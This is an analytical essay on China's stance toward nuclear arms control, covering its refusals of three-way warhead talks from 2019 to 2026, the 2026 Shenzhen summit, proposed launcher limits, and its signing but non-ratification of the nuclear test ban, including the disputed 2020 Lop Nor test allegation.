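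## Three-way nuclear talks, 2019 to 2026

As far as public sources show, no American government has offered China equal limits. Since 2019 Washington has asked China to join three-way talks, and China has refused. The terms have stayed vague, so it isn't obvious what China objects to. It could be a lower limit than the United States and Russia would get, a freeze that would stop it from building more weapons, foreign inspectors, or negotiating with two much larger nuclear powers at once. If its main objection is to inspectors, a higher limit would not address it.

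### Fu Cong's answers in 2019 and 2020

In August 2019 the United States had just left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Trump wanted China in the next agreement. On 6 August Fu Cong, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, told reporters in Beijing that China had no interest in three-way talks on nuclear reductions. In the ministry's transcript, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), he said that the gap between the arsenals made it unreasonable to expect China to take part "at this stage", and that France and Britain held the same position.

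When a reporter asked what conditions would bring China into three-way talks, Fu named none. He pointed to forums where China was already holding talks, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the regular consultations among the P5. He said the P5 were discussing strategic stability and nuclear doctrine, largely on China's initiative. All of these forums had more than three members, and none was negotiating a limit on China's warheads.

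Fu also said China would "never aspire" to reach the American and Russian level. Taken at face value, he was promising that China would accept de facto inferiority indefinitely, at the same briefing where he refused to discuss a treaty. If he meant it, China objected more to a binding limit than to having a smaller arsenal. But nobody could hold China to the promise, and its arsenal has since roughly doubled from the 290 or so warheads that Wu gave for 2019, though it remains far smaller than the other two.

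In June 2020 American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss extending or replacing New START, the treaty that limited their strategic forces. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's envoy, said afterwards that any new agreement had to restrict China as well. Fu responded on 8 July with his offer to join "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level, which the Associated Press (2020) interpreted as a demand for parity among all three countries. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* estimated that the United States and Russia each had about 6,000 warheads, counting retired ones, and that China had roughly 300. By those estimates, the United States would have had to scrap about 95 percent of its warheads to meet Fu's condition.

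Fu knew this wouldn't happen, and he didn't keep to the demand. At the same briefing, The Guardian (Nigeria) reported, he said China would participate once the other arsenals reached a "comparable" level. Two days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry asked only for a further drastic American reduction, which would "create conditions" for other nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral talks. China had given three different thresholds in three days, so it probably hadn't settled its terms for joining talks.

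The Chinese side also doubted that the invitation was genuine. Fu thought Washington wanted an excuse to leave New START and free itself of all restrictions. Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the proposal "neither serious nor sincere", according to Nation.Africa's *China rejects new US invite to join nuclear talks*. Russia gave Washington little support. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Beijing would have to agree first and that Britain and France could join too (DW, *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks*). Trump left office without a new agreement, and President Biden and Vladimir Putin then extended New START for five years.

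### Two-way consultations and Taiwan

In November 2023 senior Chinese and American officials met in Washington, without Russia, for what China called consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. According to ECFR, the American side pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for ways to reduce strategic risks. The talks reportedly made little progress. China didn't follow up, and in July 2024 it broke off the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

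According to ECFR, the Americans weren't asking China in this episode to accept a smaller arsenal or to stop building, yet China still gave them little. The gap in warheads therefore can't fully explain its reluctance. China may have disliked the request for openness, or it may have seen the talks as a favour to Washington that it could withdraw.

Breaking off the talks shows that Beijing ranked them below Taiwan. If it had thought they made China noticeably safer, suspending them in protest would have meant giving up some of its own security. That ranking fits what Chinese officials were telling Zhao at the time, that the two countries should steady their political relationship before turning to nuclear weapons.

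### New START runs out

Trump took up the idea again in his second term. In August 2025 he told reporters he thought China would be willing to join talks on "denuclearization", his word for nuclear cuts. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the request "unreasonable and unrealistic" and repeated that the two countries' nuclear forces were not on the same level. The Washington Examiner's *China dismisses Trump hopes of trilateral denuclearization talks with Russia* also records Trump's forecast that China, though "way behind", would catch up in five years. If China's government shared this forecast, it would have an obvious reason to refuse a freeze.

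New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had offered to keep to those limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because of its large and fast-growing stockpile.

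The next day, at the Conference on Disarmament, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations and no controls". He also accused China of secret nuclear tests. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the accusation and said China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its capabilities were not on the same scale. Fu had also said "at this stage" in 2019, when the gap was about twice as wide.

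Shen also regretted the treaty's end and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). China could easily support the offer, since it would have kept limits on the two largest arsenals and put none on China's.

Fu's suspicion in 2020 that Washington was using China as a pretext for dropping the treaty now looked half right. Washington had let it lapse and had given China as a reason. But Trump kept raising the subject with Xi Jinping for the rest of the year, which suggests that his interest was real.

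### What Washington proposed in 2026

DiNanno told the Geneva conference that a new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that he didn't explain where the talks would happen or what each side would get out of them. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability as a route to later arms control. Within about six weeks, American officials had described a deal with Russia alone, a deal that included China, and wider talks that would not limit weapons at first.

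Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thought the three-way format was a large part of the problem. In Kimball (2026), *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, he urged Trump to propose regular two-way talks with Beijing and saw no sign that Trump's team had done so since 2025. China had not ruled out two-way talks on reducing nuclear risks.

Yeaw gave a different account on 29 April, at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York. He said that earlier that year Washington had given Russia, China and the rest of the P5 "detailed proposals" on possible first steps, which he listed as transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal. Yeaw's list included no limit on warheads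 or missiles, and no public source shows Washington telling China how many warheads a treaty would allow it.

China has refused to discuss a limit of unknown size, so its refusals are weaker evidence than they first seem. They are compatible with rejecting every limit below parity, rejecting only bad ones, or not wanting talks. China never asked to hear the number, though, and that does count for something. A government that expected a tempting offer would probably have listened to it, and one that wanted to embarrass Washington could have demanded the number in public.

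Refusing even to hear an offer also has advantages for China, whatever the terms. By joining talks, China would concede that its arsenal is a proper subject for negotiation, and the other side would probably start by asking how many nuclear weapons it has.

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing and raised denuclearization with Xi. He said he got "a very positive response" but wouldn't say that anyone had committed to anything. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control. It announced a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Davenport reads as covering politics and economics as much as weapons.

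The visit may still have made a difference. Trump said he was holding back his signature on a $12 billion to $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a negotiating chip. China's stated reason for ending the last talks had been arms sales, so the delay reduced that obstacle for the moment. On 15 October Trump said that the United States was talking to both Russia and China about denuclearization, according to Reuters' *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation* (2026). Chinese and American officials also met quietly that year on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, but to discuss the testing allegations, according to the Arms Control Association.

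### The Shenzhen summit

Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It was the three leaders' first meeting as a group and lasted a little over an hour. Trump opened by saying that the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons.

The joint text, which appears in full in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The first three cover reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries undertake to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

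Reducing nuclear risks usually means measures against accidents and misread signals, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Preventing proliferation means stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Neither subject concerns the size of the three arsenals. The declaration sets no deadline and doesn't specify the place or level of the talks. It also contains no commitment to a treaty, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes.

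It is also weaker than the statement the same three governments approved as members of the P5 in January 2022, which made the same pledge about nuclear war and added the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons "with undiminished security for all", a phrase China favours. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that the P5's formal nuclear dialogue, under way since 2010, has produced no tangible results on arms control.

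Still, after opposing "so-called trilateral" negotiations since 2019, China hosted a three-way summit in Shenzhen in 2026 and agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear weapons. The P5 process has the format China says it likes, and it hasn't led to limits on China's arsenal either. China's position seems to depend much more on the subject of the talks than on the number of countries taking part. Its agreement to the three-way dialogue also counts a little against Kulacki's view that China insists on working through the United Nations, although a dialogue is a smaller step than a negotiation.

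#### What Xi left out

Before the meeting, the official news agency Xinhua released remarks in which Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", an old Chinese position. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he didn't repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi urged the three countries to uphold the Non-Proliferation Treaty and set up ways to manage crises, and it mentions nothing about who should disarm first.

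Others report that nothing has changed. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, writes that China "continues to insist" on substantial American and Russian cuts. To support this, the article describes China's long-standing position, but it doesn't quote a Chinese official repeating it at the summit. Both accounts can be true, since Xi left the demand out but nobody withdrew it.

The omission probably means little on its own. Xi was hosting a meeting meant to look harmonious, and telling his guests to disarm first would have undermined that. His ambassador had given the usual refusal only nine months earlier. The omission would mean more if Chinese diplomats also dropped the demand once the new dialogue began, or at the next meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

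#### Trump's 2,000 weapons

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy" and that he would love it to stop. He said "they" reply "okay, we'll [stop]", but then ask whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him to do.

If China proposed this, it is the most important event in the record. The American stockpile would fall from about 3,700 warheads to 1,700, a cut slightly larger than the entire American reserve of warheads in storage, while China's would stay at about 620. China would have offered to accept a permanent American lead of nearly 3 to 1 in return for that cut. Fu demanded far more in 2020. The offer would mean that China was willing to limit its arsenal on some terms, and that Trump thought those terms asked too much of the United States.

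No Chinese source confirms the proposal. The Arms Control Association inserted the word "stop", so it's uncertain what "they" were agreeing to do. In a longer Russian version of the quotation, in AiF's *Трамп допустил инспекции ядерных арсеналов США, России и Китая*, Trump first imagines being told to cut 2,000 warheads, then adds that it would probably be hard for "them" too. In that version "they" could be Russia and China together, and the request could be Trump's illustration of how such a bargain might go.

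The number may also be Trump's own. Flying home, he told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limits, but that it was very hard for anyone to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half" (Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). Half of 4,000 is 2,000. Trump has reported Chinese interest before, in August 2025 and May 2026. Chinese officials contradicted him the first time and didn't address the subject the second. The Fox interview is a reason to ask Chinese officials about such a trade, but it isn't good evidence that they offered one.

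Trump's remarks are better evidence about the American side. He wanted the talks more than anyone, yet he said publicly that halving his own arsenal was hard "psychologically". China's refusal is therefore not the only reason there are no three-way limits. It isn't clear that Washington would have agreed if Beijing had come to Shenzhen ready to trade a freeze for deep cuts.

### A small force that depends on hiding

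China may also stay out of talks because it wants to keep its forces hidden. If so, the size of its quota matters much less to China than what the other side would learn by checking compliance.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles on trucks, and an attacker can destroy nine out of ten of the missiles it finds. If the attacker finds all of them, 10 survive. If it finds half, 55 survive. Hiding half the missiles therefore adds 45 survivors, while building another hundred in plain view would add only 10. An inspection system that revealed the missiles' locations to the other side could ruin the deterrent without destroying any warheads.

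Even a published total would help the attacker a little. If it has found 60 missiles but doesn't know how many exist, it can't tell whether 5 or 50 remain hidden, so it can't be confident that a first strike would work. If China declared a total of 100, the attacker would know that 40 remained and could stop looking once it had found them. The United States, with 3,700 warheads and a large submarine force, loses much less by being open.

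Kimball thinks China is clearly worried about a first strike and is building up so that it can retaliate. In October 2020, Fu defended China's secrecy about how many nuclear weapons it had. He argued that China's strategy and intentions were more transparent and predictable than Washington claimed, because China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first (CGTN's *Fu Cong* (2020)).

If secrecy were the main motive, China would resist counts and inspections even under an equal limit, but it could willingly discuss doctrine and crisis communication. This fits a good deal of the record. It explains why the 2023 talks went badly with no limit under discussion, and why Xi could propose crisis-communication channels in Shenzhen. China also gives advance notice of some missile launches. It has an agreement with Russia to do so, and ECFR reports that it voluntarily notified the United States and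 other countries of two tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, while criticizing calls for a new agreement. So China will share some information, as long as it can decide each time whether to do so.

China has also been selective about visits to its nuclear sites. In March 2026 the Foreign Ministry held an arms control seminar in Beijing and organised visits to decommissioned nuclear facilities, according to Xinhua's *Chinese foreign ministry hosts seminar on advancing arms control diplomacy* (2026). China denied reports in October that Washington and Beijing had informally discussed visits to each other's national laboratories and test sites. Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* reports that Trump said before the summit that he was open to inspections in all three countries, but nobody has announced any arrangement for them.

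Secrecy is just as useful to a country that is expanding its arsenal, which weakens this explanation. A government would refuse to give a count whether it feared a first strike or wanted to build without interference. China was no more forthcoming with about 600 warheads than with 290, although a larger force would presumably have eased its fear. Its new silos are fixed and visible to satellites, so they are harder to hide than missile trucks, but outsiders still can't see how many are loaded. Published estimates of China's stockpile depend partly on guesses about that.

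An offer requiring very little inspection would help show whether China is mainly protecting its secrets or wants complete freedom to build. China should find such an offer much easier to accept in the first case, but would still refuse it in the second.

### A common limit of 700 launchers

Jeffrey Lewis's proposal comes close to that offer. All three countries would voluntarily promise to keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed launchers. Kimball estimates that China has about 550 strategic launchers in all, so it could load every one and still be about 150 below the limit.

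The table compares this with other proposed bargains. The warhead rows use the January 2026 stockpile estimates, and the ratios are simple division.

| | China | United States | US to China | What China could still add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on stockpiled warheads | 620 | 3,700 | 6 to 1 | No warheads |
| Chinese halt for a US cut of 2,000 (Trump's account) | 620 | 1,700 | 2.7 to 1 | No warheads |
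| Freeze on strategic launchers (Kimball) | about 550 | just under 800 | about 1.5 to 1 | Warheads, but no launchers |
| Common limit on deployed launchers (Lewis) | 700 | 700 | 1 to 1 | Warheads and about 150 launchers |

China is behind by a factor of six in warheads but less than two in launchers, so even a simple freeze looks much gentler on China if it covers launchers rather than warheads. In February, Kimball proposed a launcher freeze that would also include Britain and France, which together have about 100 launchers, and argued that it wouldn't weaken anybody's deterrent.

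By December his version also included a pledge not to put additional warheads on existing long-range systems. This addition could matter a great deal to China, which keeps almost all its warheads in storage and has new silos to fill. Read literally, the pledge would stop China from loading those silos, while the United States and Russia already have well over a thousand warheads deployed each.

The 700 limit avoids this problem and would need less intrusive verification than a limit on warheads, because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers reasonably well. Trucks that carry missiles are harder to count. ECFR warns that without a formal verification system the arrangement could become unstable, and a voluntary promise is easy to drop. Britain and France could join without giving anything up, which might satisfy Russia.

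Washington's interest is less clear. American officials want to slow the growth of China's stockpile, but a launcher limit wouldn't do that directly, since one missile can carry several warheads. China could pass 1,000 warheads, as the Pentagon expects it to by 2030, without breaking the limit. The United States would get a Russian promise to stay at 700, a first Chinese promise about numbers, and a baseline for later talks. It would have to keep its own deployed forces at the level it accepted under New START while it is considering adding to them.

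The feature that could make the limit acceptable to Beijing also makes it only a modest gain for Washington, and there is no public sign that either government has proposed it. If China agreed, that would show Beijing can accept an equal limit set comfortably above what it has. Whether it would accept a lower limit than the United States is a harder question, which seven years of invitations to three-way talks have not tested.

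## The nuclear test ban, signed in 1996 and never ratified

Unlike the warhead talks, which never got as far as a number, the test ban can show whether China would sign a rule that keeps it behind, because China signed the treaty. The treaty sets the same rule for every country, although the nuclear powers had carried out very different numbers of tests by 1996. In their 2000 study *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros call China's signature the first time it agreed multilaterally to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

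The case is complicated because China kept testing until two months before it signed, it has not ratified the treaty in thirty years, and the United States accused it in February 2026 of testing in secret.

### What a ban takes from the side with fewer tests

A test shows weapon designers how a warhead behaves, and they use the measurements to correct their calculations. A country that has carried out about a thousand tests can check its computer models against many results, then use the models to judge whether an ageing warhead will still work or whether a small design change is safe. China has results from only 45 tests. The ban stops new tests but lets every country keep its old data, so the gap in test experience remains. According to Wu, the ban locked China's weapons programme at a low technical level, particularly in the reliability of its warheads and its ability to design new ones.

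The gap in knowledge could even grow, because the treaty doesn't ban research, and a country with more data and money probably gets more out of research. Instead of testing, the United States runs its Stockpile Stewardship Program, which cost about $8.8 billion in 2016 (Nikitin 2016, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Between 1997 and August 2014 it also held 28 "subcritical" experiments, which use explosives to study plutonium under pressure. Washington considers them legal because they don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the United States could stay confident in its existing warheads without periodic tests.

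Gill and Medeiros report that Chinese weapons scientists were troubled by how confident the Americans were in warheads they no longer tested, and feared that American missile defences would widen the technological gap further.

But the ban held back China's warhead design without limiting the size of its arsenal. China could still build as many warheads as it liked from designs it had already tested, and its stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020. A freeze on warhead numbers would not have let it catch up this way. The test ban is therefore weaker evidence of China's willingness to stay behind than the 23 to 1 gap in past tests suggests.

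Like China, Britain had conducted 45 tests when it signed, but 24 of them were joint tests with the United States, so it presumably had help that China lacked.

### Testing while negotiating

The talks opened at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994 and ended in August 1996. China had promised in October 1993 to help finish the treaty "no later than 1996", but the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, says that China and France prevented an earlier finish and that China did so because it wanted to continue testing. After the first year, the negotiators had a 95-page draft with over a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed wording.

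China carried out six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average pace since 1964. Gill and Medeiros read this pace as a sign of urgency, and add that China had never before tested in July or August. But by their own count, China tested at almost exactly the same rate in the late 1970s, with nine tests in 38 months.

Meanwhile the other nuclear powers were ending their tests. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France broke its moratorium in September 1995 and held six tests, the last in January 1996. After that, only China was still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's Lop Nor test site, formally protested. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995.

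In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop nuclear testing after one more test. It then dropped its main objections to the draft treaty, which let the negotiations move forward. Gill and Medeiros think China's earlier demands had probably served partly to stall the talks while it finished its testing programme. After the last test, on 29 July, the government declared a moratorium, which it said was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. In the same statement it thanked the scientists and soldiers behind the bomb at length, which suggests that some of them needed reassurance.

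### What China held out for

Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer who served with the delegation in Geneva, later wrote *China and the CTBT Negotiations* for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. It describes China as a serious and constructive participant that stood firm on two points late in the talks.

One was the danger that other countries would abuse on-site inspections. A country that relies on hiding its missiles has good reason to worry about foreign inspectors. Under the final text, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, four more than a simple majority, according to NTI's reference page *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

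The other was that the treaty should take full legal force only when every country able to test had joined. Zou counts eight such countries: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. The final text requires ratification by 44 named countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists them as those eight and others with nuclear capabilities.

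This rule gave each of the 44 a veto, and India used it. India opposed the treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, and proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly instead, and 158 countries voted for it. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames Chinese stubbornness for keeping the treaty out of force. That is partly fair, but China also had an ordinary security reason for wanting India included, since a ban that bound China and left a neighbouring rival free to test would have put China at a disadvantage. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. China has not announced a test since, so it kept its moratorium even after India tested.

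China gave up its demand for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. The exception would have been a large loophole, because weapon designers can also learn from an explosion meant to dig a canal. The treaty bans these explosions but, as a concession to China, lets a review conference consider permitting them if a member asks. The first review conference takes place ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not happened yet, so China has gained nothing from this concession so far.

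Zou writes that China was not entirely satisfied with the result but thought it the best available. The American delegation similarly argued to the Conference on Disarmament that the choice was between this treaty and no treaty.

### Why China signed

Zou writes that China signed because doing so matched its long-standing support for abolishing nuclear weapons, because it wanted to keep up with the trend of the world, and because economic development needed a peaceful environment. Zou adds that China already had an effective force for self-defence. Most of these reasons are what one would expect from an officer writing for foreign readers, but the last is more interesting because it means China thought its existing force was enough.

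The Chinese government was divided over signing. According to Gill and Medeiros, the army and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" and needed more tests. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would encourage further American and Russian disarmament. The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry. Gill and Medeiros suspect the leadership had decided in principle by 1993, possibly expecting that China could keep testing until the treaty entered into force.

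Scholars disagree about what tipped the balance.

Johnston's *Social States*, a book on China in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, argues that China signed the test ban out of concern for its image and got no material compensation. The book treats the test ban as one of the cases where a state cooperates although doing so isn't in its material interest. Johnston looked for contrary evidence, such as side payments or sanctions that might explain Chinese compliance (Olson 2012). Another reviewer, Ambrosetti (2009), summarises the puzzle as a rising power joining arms control bodies that offered no gain in relative power and might constrain it.

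Japan's freeze on grants to China doesn't look large enough to have decided whether China signed. China tested twice in 1996 while the grants were still frozen, and Tokyo never suspended the loans that made up most of its aid. Money was certainly involved, and the two countries began negotiating about $5.3 billion in loans soon after the signature. The freeze may also have helped the Foreign Ministry's argument, and some analysts think it made China call off a test in autumn 1995.

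*Coercive Engagement* agrees that China signed without material inducement or coercion, but explains the signature differently. It argues that the United States and its allies held Chinese leaders to their own public commitments, so that refusing to sign would have exposed them as hypocrites. On this account China's beliefs never changed. The slogans the chapter cites, "peaceful rise" and "peaceful development", became common only in the 2000s, which makes them a poor explanation for a signature in 1996. The argument could rest instead on China's decades of speeches in favour of disarmament.

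One explanation is that China signed because it had already done the tests it needed. In 1999 the Cox Report, from a US congressional inquiry, claimed that China had stolen information on several American warheads, including the most advanced, the W-88. Beijing replied that it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros point out that either account would have given China more confidence in its designs than Western analysts assumed. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (The Japan Times, 1999) instead described China's weapons as still incomplete, and speculated that China expected a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary.

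The laboratories' complaint that they weren't ready counts only slightly against this explanation, because weapon designers nearly always want another test. In the late 1970s President Carter dropped a nearly finished test ban after hearing that the United States needed more tests to keep its warheads reliable and develop new ones.

China could sign without giving up much if it expected the treaty never to enter into force. The rule requiring 44 ratifications, which China had pushed for, made that quite likely once India refused to join.

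The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | China signs when it stands alone against nearly everyone, without payment | Good on the signature, but it doesn't explain the hurried last tests |
| Finished designs | China tests until it has enough, signs, and has little need to test again | Good on the timing, though the laboratories said they needed more |
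| A cheap signature | China signs, doesn't ratify, and continues testing while the treaty is not in force | Good on ratification, poor on testing, which officially ended before China signed |

The weakest explanation is that China signed because signing required little of it. If China had wanted only the credit for signing, it could have delayed its moratorium until the treaty entered into force, which still has not happened. Instead it stopped testing after its competitors had, when it could have continued alone.

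Concern for China's reputation, under pressure from almost every government, explains why the leadership overruled its own military, and the completion of its warhead designs explains why it did so in the summer of 1996 and not in 1994. The record isn't enough to separate the two explanations completely, because China never faced the same pressure while its designs were clearly unfinished.

American law also gave China a more hard-headed reason to sign. In 1992 Congress banned US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton then extended the moratorium until a test ban entered into force, on the assumption that countries would sign one by 30 September 1996. If China had wrecked the treaty and gone on testing, the United States would have been free to resume testing, and its laboratories were much better than China's. It is unclear how seriously Beijing took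 this possibility, since Clinton had kept extending the moratorium while China tested.

### Why China hasn't ratified

China officially favours the treaty. The Foreign Ministry's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) supports early entry into force and promises that the government will "continue to promote the ratification". A ministry statement from a few years later adds that the government has submitted the treaty for ratification. That decision is up to the National People's Congress, which doesn't normally obstruct the leadership, so the delay is almost certainly the leadership's choice.

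Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator in 1996, gave a franker explanation in *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014). He blamed American behaviour for China's hesitation to ratify and wrote that if the United States ratified, "China would definitely follow". His criticism of Washington has some basis. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The Bush administration said it wouldn't seek ratification, and President Obama promised to pursue it but never pressed for a vote.

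Waiting for Washington was a choice, though. Britain, France and Russia all ratified without the United States. China could ratify tomorrow and the treaty would still not be in force, because eight other required countries would be missing:

| Country | Position | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed, not ratified | 1996 |
| United States | Signed, Senate rejected it in 1999 | 1992 |
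| Russia | Ratified, then revoked its ratification in November 2023 | 1990 (Soviet Union) |
| Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed, not ratified | None |
| India, Pakistan | Not signed | 1998 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 2017 |

China has most likely delayed ratification because it doesn't want to be more tightly bound than the United States. It could also be holding ratification back to trade for something later, or to be able to withdraw quickly if Washington resumes testing. That last concern is plausible, since President Trump said in late 2025 that he wanted to resume tests "on an equal basis" with Moscow and Beijing.

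The American case also shows that refusing to ratify the test ban doesn't necessarily mean a government is worried about being behind in test experience. No country gains more from freezing the world's test experience than the United States, yet its Senate voted against ratification.

#### What a signature obliges China to do

National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* explains that a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For a test ban, a nuclear test is about the clearest example of an act that would do so. The duty lapses if the country makes clear that it doesn't intend to join, which China has never done. The United States came closer to doing so in 2007, when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote that the administration did not support the treaty.

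Chinese diplomats tend to base the promise on China's own moratorium. Isachenkov and Keaten report that in February 2026 Ambassador Shen Jian said that "we abide by our commitment to suspend nuclear testing". China's inferiority in test experience is therefore somewhere between frozen and de facto, because China has promised not to catch up, but a government can end a suspension more easily than it can leave a treaty.

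China does take part in much of the treaty's verification work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and it certified four of them in China in 2017, according to CTBTO's *Remarkable progress*. China also donated equipment for a large inspection exercise in 2014. But no country can demand a real inspection until the treaty enters into force, so China and the other holdouts are blocking inspections at every test site in the world.

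### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) wrote that no signatory had conducted a nuclear test explosion since signing. The United States disputes this. In 2019 it accused Russia of secret tests, and DiNanno accused China of the same in his Geneva speech of 6 February 2026.

According to Isachenkov and Keaten, he said that China had set off nuclear explosions, that it had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", and that its military had tried to hide them. AFP's *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026) reports that he dated one test to 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that eleven days after he spoke, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, 720 kilometres away. Yeaw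 said there was very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion, and that the data didn't fit an earthquake or mining.

By autumn the claimed yield was 10 tons, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is around 1,500 times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb and much less than "hundreds of tons", although DiNanno may have been talking about other tests that China was preparing. Yeaw says that China used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reached the surrounding rock. If so, the explosion was larger than it would appear from the shaking, and any estimate of its size depends on assumptions about the chamber.

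#### What the monitors recorded

The CTBTO, which runs the station in Kazakhstan, was more cautious. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the station recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that. He said that nobody could confidently assess the cause "with this data alone".

Something shook the ground on 22 June 2020, but the monitoring data don't establish what it was. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, which might settle the question if Washington published it. The phrase "a singular explosion" is also hard to reconcile with two events 12 seconds apart, though the second could have been falling rock or something unrelated.

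Even a confirmed explosion may not have been nuclear. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, in order to improve detection of such tests. The experiment shows that a conventional blast can imitate a nuclear one. It also suggests that American experts still find decoupled tests hard to identify.

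China's embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The accusation came at a convenient time for Washington, a day after New START expired and while Trump was pressing China to join new talks. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* asks both whether China tested and what Washington gains by making the charge now. The accusation could still be true, but Washington's motive is a reason to want evidence.

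#### What a small secret test would mean

If the allegation is true, China broke the central promise of the treaty, because the five nuclear-weapon states agreed in the 1990s that the ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. It would also give those who argue that China signs limits and evades them an example they have lacked. This kind of example would matter most to someone designing a compute quota, because the alleged cheating was far below the level that the monitoring network can reliably detect.

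Even so, the breach would be limited. The 2002 National Academy panel judged that America's adversaries couldn't significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect. Chinese designers might have learned something from a 10-ton test about a warhead's safety or the accuracy of their models, but it could hardly have replaced the thousand or so tests that China lacks. On that reading, the ban still restrained China for a quarter of a century, and China went to great trouble to avoid being seen to break it.

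The two governments may have discussed visits in their quiet talks about the charge. CNN reported on 6 October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today on 9 October that they had made no such proposal.

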